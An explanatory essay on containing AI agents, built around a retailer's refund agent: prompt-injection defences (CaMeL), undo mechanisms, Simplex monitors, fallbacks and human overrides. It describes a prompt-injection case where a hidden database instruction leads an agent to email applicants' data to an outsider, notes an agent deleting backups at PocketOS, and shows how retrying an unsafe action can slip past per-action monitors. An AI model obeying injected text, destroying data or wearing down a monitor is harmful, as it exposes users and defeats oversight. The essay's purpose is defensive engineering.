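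| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 2.1% |

GPT-5.5 completed only six fewer tasks with ordinary CaMeL, which could be chance, but on a second set of tasks its score fell from 86.6% to 73.2%. The researchers had also switched off CaMeL's policies on data, and turning them on might block more tasks.

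Most failures occurred because the program was fixed before anyone had seen the data. The agent couldn't add a step when a result showed that one was needed. Sometimes an agent returned data for the wrong machine or dates and the program continued anyway, so the safeguard itself introduced errors. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that some tasks are impossible under this separation, such as following steps written in an untrusted document.

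The benefit of CaMeL is harder to see in the table because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. But these attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large competition, attackers who adapted found weaknesses in every leading model tested.

Protecting each agent separately also left the system open to attack. In one demonstration, a database contained a hidden instruction to email job applicants' details to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the one that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the database text into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by passing instructions and data separately, and no attack succeeded against it. If the retailer split its refund work among three agents, it would need the same separation at each handoff.

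Even then, the protection covers only what the system tracks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that a program can reveal a private note without sending it anywhere, by taking one path if the note contains a 1 and another if it doesn't. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds that CaMeL's labels miss some of these leaks.

### What tight limits cost

The main objection to these limits is that they make agents less useful, so people will work around them. Huang and Zhou agree that tighter containment reduces what an agent can do. The size of the reduction seems to depend on the kind of limit. The software rules tested by Hong and colleagues didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, while CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by 5 to 13 percentage points and some models' rates by far more. A rule check rejects one action and lets the agent try another, but a fixed plan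 like CaMeL's prevents the agent from reacting to what it finds. It therefore makes sense to begin with checks on individual actions, and to add fixed plans where an agent both reads text from strangers and has dangerous tools.

Some limits make an agent more useful. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, has a mode in which the agent works without stopping for approval. Huang and Zhou attribute this to its sandbox, which limits the damage the agent can do. Without a sandbox, users get so many approval requests that they start to click "approve" by reflex.

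There is less evidence on how often people bypass limits. The excess permissions on GitHub are consistent with people granting broad access to save trouble later, but the figures don't show why people granted them. Crane's token suggests that defaults matter too, since a narrower default would have taken him no extra effort.

The retailer can find out whether its limits are causing trouble. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. At three minutes each, handling 40 valid refunds a day that exceed the $500 cap takes staff two hours. If there are 1,000, the work takes 50 hours, and somebody will soon want to give the agent a broader credential. IMDA recommends an explicit procedure for granting extra permissions, which would let the team raise the cap in the payment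 service and leave the agent's other limits in place.

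## Making actions reversible

The agent that misread the returns policy issues 83 wrongful refunds an hour without reaching the retailer's overall hourly cap. Each refund costs the retailer less if it can get the money back, and nothing if the payment is still pending when someone finds the error. The retailer has to arrange for either option before the agent acts.

### Three kinds of action

Actions differ in how much an undo can recover:

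- *Reversible:* the system can restore exactly what was there before. If the agent marks the wrong order as refunded, the database can bring back the old row.
- *Compensable:* a second action makes up for most of the harm. The retailer can ask a customer to return $50, but some customers will have spent it, and asking takes staff time.
- *Irreversible:* nobody can take it back. An email that shows one customer another's order is an example.

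Whether an action can be reversed also depends on timing and preparation. A retailer can undo a change to an order's status until the warehouse reads it and ships a replacement. *L3M* (2026), a design for an agent's harness, has a separate class for actions where the harness can restore the agent's own state but the result may already have reached the outside world. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests copying an email before the agent deletes it, so that it can be restored.

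Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turned this classification into a gate. Before an agent changes any data, their software looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the change, and scores each step:

| Way back | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | *w* |
| An inverse that works only under some condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
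| None | 0 |

Here *w* is the rule author's confidence, up to 1. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks any action that scores below 0.80. If compensating for a refund loses 30% of the refund's value, the refund scores at most 0.7, so the gate would block every refund the agent tried to pay.

A similar problem appeared when Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. With the gate, the average task score, from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18. On the retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, and one fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure only task completion, so they miss any harm the gate may have prevented. Still, it seems better to use the classification to decide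 how much checking an action gets than to forbid every action that isn't reversible.

### Snapshots and transactions

Exact undo is mostly limited to data the company controls. A *snapshot* is a copy of that data at one moment. A *transaction* is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Until the program *commits* the transaction, which makes the changes permanent, it can *roll back*, undoing all of them.

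GoEx, the system that Patil and colleagues built in 2024, was an early attempt to give agents both. Their argument was that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to read code beforehand, but they can only afford to wait for the result if they can undo it or limit the damage. For databases, GoEx offered two kinds of undo:

- It could hold a transaction open until the user accepted the result. This guarantees the undo but makes the database slower.
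- It could ask the model to write a reverse command along with the original, then try both on a small test database that the model also designed. Other users don't have to wait, but the model can get the reverse command wrong.

For calls to outside services, GoEx recorded which reverse calls had worked, so the model could be "wrong at most once" for each new call. A single error was enough to cause the damage at PocketOS. Patil and colleagues described the design but did not measure how well it worked.

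*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the model. It applies an agent's file changes to a shadow copy that only the agent's task can see, and discards the copy if something goes wrong. In 15 trials with scripted mistakes, discarding the copy took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left nothing behind, and allowed the task to resume every time. Two common ways of restoring files with Git, the version control tool, each left a median of 73 differences, and no task could resume. Adding a clean-up command to Git fixed 12 of the 15 trials.

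Cordon's rollback is fast partly because Cordon does much of the work in advance. Larger workspaces take longer to copy. The whole recovery, including the failed step and the check that the task could continue, took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git, and either would be fast enough for a refund agent.

Parallax (Fokou, 2026) saves the existing state before any destructive action so that the action can be undone. It is best known for blocking 98.9% of 280 test attacks, but that figure measures the checks that run before an action, so it is not evidence that the undo works. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote systems and reports little overhead.

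The agent must not be able to delete the snapshot, as PocketOS's agent deleted the backups. Restoring a snapshot also discards every change made since it was taken. If the retailer restored a six-hour-old copy of its order database, it would lose about 2,500 decisions, nearly all of them correct. It would do better to use its log to find the affected orders and correct only those.

### Pairing each step with a way back

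A database transaction can't reach into a customer's bank account. For actions that leave the company, engineers often use a *saga*, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987. It pairs each step *T* with a compensating step *C*. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to teams of agents. They write the full sequence as

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, *C*ₙ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

If step *j* fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ₋₁ back to *C*₁. A refund might look like this:

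| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the item as refunded | Restore the old status |
| 2 | Deduct the loyalty points the customer earned on it | Give the points back |
| 3 | Pay $50 | Ask for the money back |
| 4 | Email the customer | Send a correction |

If the payment fails because the card has been closed, the system gives the points back and then restores the status. If it restored the status first, a new refund could start before the points were back and deduct them twice. The payment comes late in the sequence so that a fault in the loyalty system never forces the retailer to ask for money back.

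Each step in a saga either happens completely or not at all, and a failure leaves the records consistent if the compensations work. But unfinished work is visible, so the customer might see the points disappear and return. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which. If a flight booking fails, for example, it can cancel the hotel and train bookings that depend on it. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM achieved better consistency than models alone in scenarios such as planning a Thanksgiving dinner around the time the turkey must go in the oven. These scenarios test planning, so they provide little evidence of how often real compensations fail.

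A saga also starts compensating only when a step fails. Under the misread returns policy, every step succeeds, so nothing triggers the compensations. Someone has to notice the error and then ask customers for the money back. Each day of errors affects 2,000 customers, which means 100 hours of work at three minutes per customer.

STRATUS, another system, can also reverse steps that succeeded. According to Kang and colleagues, it keeps a stack of the actions taken and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep a group of actions or have an "Undo Agent" reverse them. It can therefore undo a step that succeeded but made things worse, provided the score measures that kind of harm. Kang and colleagues also object that people can inspect how an action would be reversed only after it has run.

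### Holding an action until something has checked it

If an action can't be undone, the remaining option is to delay it. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours. Cordon holds messages, payments and other external actions in an *outbox* until the system has checked the whole task.

Chen and colleagues state the conditions for letting a task *T* take effect as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

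The arrow means that a task may commit only if everything on the right is true:

- valid(*T*, *C*ₜ): the task satisfies the conditions that apply at that moment, *C*ₜ. These are what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do, and the company's policy.
- staged(*E*): the outside effects *E* are all still in the outbox.
- recoverable(*W*, *D*): the system can still undo the local writes *W* and deletions *D*.

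The time *t* matters because conditions can change while an action waits. For example, a customer may withdraw a claim after the agent has approved it.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes it, and prepares to post the summary in a team chat. Each step is routine, but Cordon records that the summary came from the log, so it can stop the message even if the summary doesn't contain the exact key.

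The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a violation. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45 violations. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the same kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the perfect score mainly shows that the rules work as intended. It doesn't show how Cordon would handle a violation that no rule covers. Chen and colleagues also say the guarantees don't extend to tools whose effects Cordon can't observe.

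When an approver accepted every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds, 22.7% longer than the 25.6 seconds it took without Cordon. A busy staff member would probably add much more delay. When the approver rejected risky requests, tasks ended early and so took slightly less time than without Cordon. On subsets of two standard benchmarks with ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

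### One refund from start to finish

The retailer could combine these mechanisms as follows:

1. **Propose.** The agent submits an order number and an item. The order system looks up the price, $50, and the customer's card, and attaches a reference number.
2. **Stage.** The harness writes the new order status to a shadow copy and puts the payment and the email in the outbox. Nothing has left the retailer yet.
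3. **Validate.** Ordinary software checks the warehouse record, the return deadline and the $500 limit. If any check fails, the harness discards the staged changes.
4. **Release.** The harness saves a list of what it is about to do. It then updates the order, sends the payment, records the payment service's reply and sends the email.
5. **Compensate.** If staff later find that the refund was wrong, they correct the order and ask for the money back.

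A crash during the first three steps is easy to handle, because the harness can discard the work or repeat the checks. A crash in step 4 is harder to handle if it happens after the payment service has paid but before the harness has recorded the reply. When the harness restarts, its list still shows the payment as ready to send. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, describes a similar case in which a charge goes through but the reply is lost.

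If the harness assumes the payment went out, the customer may never get the money. If it sends the payment again, the customer may be paid twice and get $100. The harness can safely resend the payment with the same reference number, because the payment service pays each number only once. If a service doesn't support such numbers and nothing proves that the first attempt failed, Cordon leaves the case for audit or compensation instead of resending the action.

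### How a retry can pay twice

Engineers call such a reference number an *idempotency key*, because it makes a request idempotent: repeating it has no further effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how much these keys matter. The study ran nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment, and made some requests go wrong. At first only two kinds of action accepted keys. Li then let every action that needed a key accept one. The table shows how often four of the models duplicated an action:

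| What happened to the request | Keys on two kinds of action | Keys wherever needed |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service was still working on it when the agent stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

When a reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases, because they first checked whether it had already happened. But this check fails if the first request is still in progress. For example, an agent might look for a payment, find nothing and pay again, and then the first payment goes through.

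Li proves that even a better model can't ensure that a request takes effect exactly once by checking alone, unless it knows the longest time a request can take. Suppose one request is lost and another is slow. Until the slow one takes effect, the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that eventually retries the lost request will therefore also retry the slow one if the delay is long enough, causing a duplicate.

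Waiting works if delays are short. When every slow request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84%. Keys, with simple software to attach them, gave the right result in 94%, and the average run took a minute and a half. The exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will miss requests that take longer.

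Software that silently repeated failed requests cut the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so the retailer still needs reconciliation to find double payments.

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate action only if the retry carries the same key. In the few cases where an agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, the action happened twice. Restoring an agent from a snapshot can cause the same problem. An ordinary program would send an identical request after a restart, but a language model generates the request again, and the new request may differ.

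*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated bank. An agent created a reference number and transferred the money. The researchers then restored the agent to a point before the transfer, and it created a new number and paid again. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The test used a single model, Qwen3-32B, but the researchers also found reports of repeated actions and related problems in 12 agent frameworks. They proposed having a second model compare each new request with the log of earlier ones, but had not built or tested this check.

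The retailer has a simpler fix because its order system already creates the number. That number has to be tied to the returned item rather than to the agent's request. If the order system issued a new number for each refund request, a restored agent would repeat the request, receive a second number and issue the refund twice.

### What a delay costs

A hold gives the retailer extra time to find an error. If every refund waits in the outbox for a while, the loss becomes

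loss = wrong payments per hour × cost of each × (hours until stopped − hours held).

With a 24-hour hold, the retailer has 36 hours instead of 12 to find the misread policy before the loss reaches $50,000. That isn't enough for a team that checks only on weekdays, because 48 hours of wrongful refunds, worth $200,000, would go out in the 72 hours between Friday's check and Monday's. The hold would have to last 60 hours to keep that loss to $50,000.

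A 24-hour hold on refunds keeps about $300,000 of honest customers' money waiting at any time. On an ordinary day, it delays about 5,900 correct refunds to give the retailer a chance to catch 40 wrong ones, worth $2,000 in total. The retailer can catch those only if someone checks the queue.

To make fewer customers wait, the retailer could hold all refunds for a day after a change to the returns policy, the model or the software, when a new systematic error is most likely, and hold only large or unusual ones the rest of the time. This would miss errors that start for other reasons, such as customers learning to fake photographs of damage.

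No practical hold is long enough to cover every delay in detection. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, so a 48-hour hold would not have helped unless someone had reviewed the queue.

### When the restored agent repeats its mistake

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or repairing it. The review calls rollback "the rarest capability".

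Rollback would also leave many failures unfixed. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have done the same thing again. In the other four, the error had already spread to information the agents shared.

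A model also made these judgements, and in 92 of the runs no action touched an outside system. But the reason for the low number applies to the retailer too. If staff discover the misread policy, restore yesterday's order database and restart the agent, it will misread the policy again and approve the same 2,000 claims. Staff have to correct the policy text, or add a deadline check in software, before restarting it.

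## Switching to a safe fallback

While staff correct the refund agent's policy text, about 417 new requests arrive every hour, and the retailer still has to handle them. A *fallback* is a simpler, trusted way of operating that takes over when the AI component can't be relied on. The retailer's fallback might be a short list of fixed rules, and a driverless car's might be braking to a stop. Deciding when to switch is hard because switching too late won't prevent the loss, while switching too often leaves the AI component with little to do.

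### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. As Nesti, Salamini and colleagues explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network;
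- a simple controller that engineers can analyse and trust;
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge.

The design is still current. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the runtime safety layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models.

The monitor has to hand over while the fallback can still recover from every state the system might reach before the fallback takes effect. Let *R* be the set of states from which the fallback can recover, *x* the current state and *τ* the time until the fallback takes effect. The model may stay in charge only while

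Reach(*x*, *τ*) ⊆ *R*,

where Reach(*x*, *τ*) contains every state the system could reach within that time, whatever the model does. It isn't enough for the current state to be recoverable, because the model could still make things worse before the switch.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². Braking takes

15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 m.

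If the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond to the monitor, the car covers another 7.5 m first. The monitor also checks only every 0.1 seconds, so if it decides to wait, the car travels 1.5 m before the next check. The monitor therefore has to switch by

22.5 + 7.5 + 1.5 = 31.5 m.

This assumes the car doesn't speed up in the meantime. If the model could accelerate at 3 m/s² for those 0.6 seconds, the car would reach 16.8 m/s and the distance would grow to about 38 m. A speed limiter outside the model's control would keep it at 31.5 m. On a wet road where the brakes work half as well, the car would need 54 m to stop.

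The monitor also has to detect the obstacle in time. If its detector is reliable only up to 25 m, the car can't safely go faster than about 13 m/s.

### Results on real and simulated vehicles

In one of the two versions Nesti and colleagues built, a neural network balanced a rod upright on a rotating arm. The monitor computed an index that was 0 when the rod was perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller could recover. The simple controller took over when the index rose above 1 and gave control back only when the index fell below 0.1. This gap, called *hysteresis*, stops the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

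Strictly, the monitor should have checked the rod's predicted position rather than its current one. The researchers left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. Leaving it out never caused a problem in their experiments, but they advise other designers to take it into account.

Their other machine was a rover that drove along a corridor. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide.

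The switching rule depends on an accurate prediction of how the machine will move. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this with a robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They repeatedly made its main controller steer the wrong way and varied how far ahead the monitor looked. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety proof, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. The real robot behaved differently:

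| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.7 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors, so the researchers found the 0.75-second margin by testing, and the proof doesn't guarantee it. Looking further ahead also makes the monitor switch earlier, but the drawback may be small. With a neural network driving and a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the fallback took over about once per run on a street course, for around a second.

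False alarms were a bigger problem for Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*. They started from an earlier design in which a simple laser-based detector stops the car if the driving model has missed an obstacle. That detector doesn't know where the lanes are, so it also brakes for obstacles in the next lane. Their new version lets it use the driving model's own lane detection. They tested both on a simulated car whose driving model ignored the obstacle, with 10 runs for each case:

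| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 | 10 |
| Earlier design | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

The safety proof assumes that obstacles stand still, that the sensors work and that the lane detection is correct. The researchers didn't test what happens when the lane detection fails. They do restrict the monitor to model outputs that neither feed the model's obstacle detector nor depend on it. A fault in an output that feeds the detector could mislead both the model and the monitor.

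In a separate test, the monitor reported the missed obstacle to the driving software so that the software could plan a way around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. When there is time, replanning seems a better first response than braking, and the monitor can still brake if the new plan is unsafe.

A monitor protects only against the hazards it checks for. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip checkpoints or enter restricted areas without crashing. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults. A monitor that also checked the route raised the share of successful trips from 44% to 73%.

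### Can the model be replaced freely?

Simplex seems to offer a large practical benefit. If safety depends only on the monitor and the fallback, a company can install a new model without repeating the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out conditions under which this is true:

- The model can act only through the monitor.
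- The monitor works out the whole set of allowed actions, and that set is very unlikely to contain an unsafe one.
- The designers have shown separately that the fallback is safe.

The limit on the chance of an accident then holds for any model, even an adversarial one, though a worse model triggers the fallback more often.

Many systems instead test each proposed action separately, which breaks the second condition. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions, and the agent can try something else after each rejection. If the test's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 10 unsafe proposals gets through is

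1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 50 proposals it is 92%. So a new model that retries more often could make the system less safe even if the monitor stays the same. This is a problem when the monitor is a second AI model that judges each refund, but not when it is a fixed rule like the $500 cap.

A more basic limit applies when the monitor can see only part of the situation. Take an action that is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Wan and colleagues prove that

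*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

Here *α* is the chance that the monitor allows the action when it is unsafe, and *β* is the chance that it blocks the action when it is safe. *δ* measures how different the two situations look to the monitor, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable).

Suppose the retailer can't tell an AI-generated photograph of a broken vase from a real one, so *δ* is 0. A check that passes at most 1% of the fakes must then refuse at least 99% of the genuine claims. Neither a better agent nor a different threshold can change that. Even if *δ* were 0.5, the check would have to refuse at least 49% of the genuine claims.

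The retailer can still avoid having to judge the photograph. It could pay only once the customer has sent the vase back, which is safe whether or not the picture is real. It could also stop accepting photographs as proof, or pass these claims to staff, who can ask for more evidence.

The vehicle experiments depart from these conditions. Information from the model is harmless if it can only make the monitor stricter, but the lane detection in Synergistic Simplex makes the monitor more lenient. A new driving model would therefore need new evidence that its lane detection works. The rover's small side zones were acceptable partly because its network never output a speed above 1 m/s, so a faster network might need larger zones. I think the promise holds best for simple, fixed limits like a payment cap, and that with other limits a team should list the monitor's assumptions about the model before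 replacing the model.

### Circuit breakers and reduced service

The same pattern also works outside vehicles. *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations work, uses a rules engine as the monitor between AI agents and verified programs such as solvers. Ordinary online services often use a *circuit breaker*, which counts a component's recent failures and stops sending it requests when there are too many. After a pause, the circuit breaker sends a few trial requests and resumes normal service if they succeed.

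The hard part is choosing how many failures should trip the breaker. Suppose the retailer's order system and payment service together reject 2% of the agent's actions on a normal day, for example because an order number is missing. The breaker checks requests in blocks of 100, and each block takes about 14 minutes to arrive. When it trips, staff handle all requests for half an hour, which takes about 10 hours of their time in total. The last column shows the chance that a single block trips the breaker after a fault raises the rejection rate to 15%.

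| Rejections needed to trip | False trips | Staff time spent on them | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | About 5 a day | About 50 hours a day | Over 99.9% |
| 8 in 100 | One every 11 days | 1 hour a day | 99% |
| 10 in 100 | One every 10 months | 2 minutes a day | 94% |

The lowest threshold costs far more and catches hardly any additional faults. If the breaker misses the fault in one block, it will probably trip 14 minutes later. The figures assume that rejections are independent, but in practice they come in clusters, for example when one customer keeps resubmitting a faulty request. The retailer should therefore test its threshold on a few weeks of past logs.

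A breaker can also count slow answers as failures. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Resiliency in Distributed Systems* suggests basing the time limit on the 99.9th percentile of normal response times. At exactly that limit, the retailer would discard about 10 good answers a day. The retailer shouldn't simply repeat failed requests, since Brooker (2022) argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that retries mostly make matters worse. Overload often triggers retries, which then add to the load.

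For losses that build up, the switching rule gives a latest moment in dollars. The worst error that stays under the retailer's overall hourly cap loses $6,250 an hour. If the retailer compares its records every hour and needs another hour to halt payments, it could lose $12,500 more after deciding to wait. It therefore has to switch before the loss passes

$50,000 − $12,500 = $37,500.

It should normally switch much sooner, because pausing the agent costs less than that.

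The retailer then needs something to take the agent's place:

- **Fixed rules.** Software pays for returned goods if the warehouse recorded them before the deadline and the price is under $500. Returns make up 60% of valid refunds, so this would settle about 3,600 of them a day.
- **Reduced service.** The website keeps accepting requests but decides them later. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation* describes a similar arrangement for databases, in which customers can still read data while a queue holds their changes.
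- **A human queue.** Staff decide the cases. All 10,000 requests would take 500 hours a day, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts, so the queue would soon overflow unless the rules had settled many of them first.

Some engineers distrust fallbacks altogether. Amazon almost never uses them in its distributed systems, according to the AWS article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019). The article gives the example of an airport where the display boards fail and staff write flight times on whiteboards, which are hard to read and update, and easy to get wrong.

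This objection is serious because an unused fallback can develop faults that nobody notices. Knight Capital's old Power Peg function shows what can happen when a company runs code it hasn't tested for years, although it wasn't a fallback. The retailer can reduce the risk by sending 100 ordinary requests a day through its fixed rules. The objection is also weaker for AI components than for ordinary software. If a database fails, making it more reliable may be better than writing a fallback, but nobody yet knows how to make a language model reliable enough to do without one.

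### The Cruise collision

A fallback can also cause the harm itself. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds after the taxi hit her:

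| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly records a side impact |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

She survived with severe injuries. The taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet if its software hadn't detected a spinning wheel and stopped the car.

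The fallback was to pull over. The goal of such a fallback is what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Leaving the traffic lane can be sensible after a side impact from another car, but it was the worst available choice with a person under the car. The software chose its response based on its own interpretation of the collision, and it had just lost track of the pedestrian.

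Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff, and should not have moved until it had located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. Waiting would have caused little delay, since staff connected within five seconds. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them move.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's summary of its investigation, the company said a car with the updated software would have stayed still in this collision.

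### When no safe state exists

Stopping isn't always safe. A stopped car may be on a railway crossing or on fire, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. In such cases designers have to choose the least harmful option, and they can do much of that work in advance.

The best approach is to keep the system out of states from which no fallback could recover. A car can wait before a railway crossing until there is room on the other side, and it can drive slowly enough to stop within the distance its sensors cover. In both cases the monitor applies the switching rule early, before the car enters an unrecoverable state.

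If the system gets into such a state anyway, it helps to rank the fallbacks by how much information each one requires. Staying still after a collision requires less than pulling over, because the car doesn't have to detect what is underneath it. So the car should stay still by default, call for help and move once a person confirms that moving is safe. It should move without confirmation only when it has strong evidence that staying is more dangerous, such as an approaching train.

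Suppose dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. Moving at once is then justified only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. When a car has just hit something it can't identify, the chance is much higher than that. On the railway crossing, staying is far more dangerous, so the car should move even if the chance that someone is underneath is much higher than 1 in 10,000.

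The refund agent has no completely safe state either. Halting all refunds protects the retailer, but each hour leaves another 250 customers waiting for a total of $12,500 they are owed. An hour's pause does little harm, but a two-week pause could leave some customers unable to pay a bill. The retailer should set a time limit on the pause as well as a loss limit on the agent. For example, it could hold all refunds for an hour while staff look for the fault, then use the fixed rules to refund returned goods and have staff decide the remaining claims, oldest first.

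## Giving people a working way to intervene

Several of the safeguards so far depend on a person, such as the reviewer who decides a referred claim or the manager who halts payments. An override helps only if that person can use it in time, and at PocketOS Crane had none. A design can give people four kinds:

- *Approving beforehand:* the action waits until a person allows it.
- *Stopping:* a person halts the system while it is running.
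- *Taking over:* a person does the work in the system's place.
- *Reversing:* a person corrects a decision afterwards, sometimes because someone affected by it has appealed.

For each of these, the person needs authority, information, time, capacity and practice. The retailer could supply them like this:

| | Approving | Stopping | Taking over | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewers can refuse without asking a manager | Anyone on the refund team can pause the agent | Staff accounts can pay and decline claims | Staff can overrule the agent and pay |
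| Information | The screen shows what the payment will do and whether anyone can undo it | An alert gives the loss so far | The file shows which steps the agent has completed | The log links the decision to its facts, and the customer gets a reason |
| Time | The payment waits in the outbox | The alert comes well before the loss limit | The system holds payments during the handover | Customers have 60 days to appeal |
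| Capacity | Referrals stay below what reviewers can handle | Someone is on duty at night | Fixed rules settle most claims first | The team sets aside hours for appeals |
| Practice | Managers plant wrong claims among the real ones | The team runs a pause drill each month | Staff decide some claims from scratch every week | Staff trace and correct a test batch |

One missing item can make an override useless. Knight Capital's senior staff, for example, had the information but no procedure for acting on it.

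A person's ability to take over from an AI system is easy to overestimate. Waymo employs remote assistants for its driverless taxis, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they don't watch the cars continuously. They answer questions that a car sends, and the car can reject their advice. This may be safer than driving by remote control, but an assistant who notices a problem before the car does can't necessarily correct it.

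Appeals matter most for the 60 valid claims that the agent declines each day, because the customer is often the only person who knows the decision was wrong. Suppose half of those customers appeal, along with a tenth of the 3,940 whom the agent rightly declined. Staff would hear 424 appeals a day, which is 21 hours of work at three minutes each, and would find 30 valid claims. The daily random sample of declined claims finds only about three. The retailer still needs the sample, though, because appeals miss customers who give up without appealing.

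### The retailer's pause button

A stop override needs an answer to five questions before the agent goes live:

| Question | Answer for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Who acts? | The refund team's shift leader, then the finance manager on call |
| On what signal? | A phone alert when the hourly comparison finds that payments exceed approved refunds by more than $1,000 |
| Through which control? | A button that makes the payment service reject the agent's credential |
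| Within what time? | 15 minutes for the shift leader, then 15 for the finance manager |
| What if nobody answers? | The payment service pauses the agent automatically after 30 minutes |

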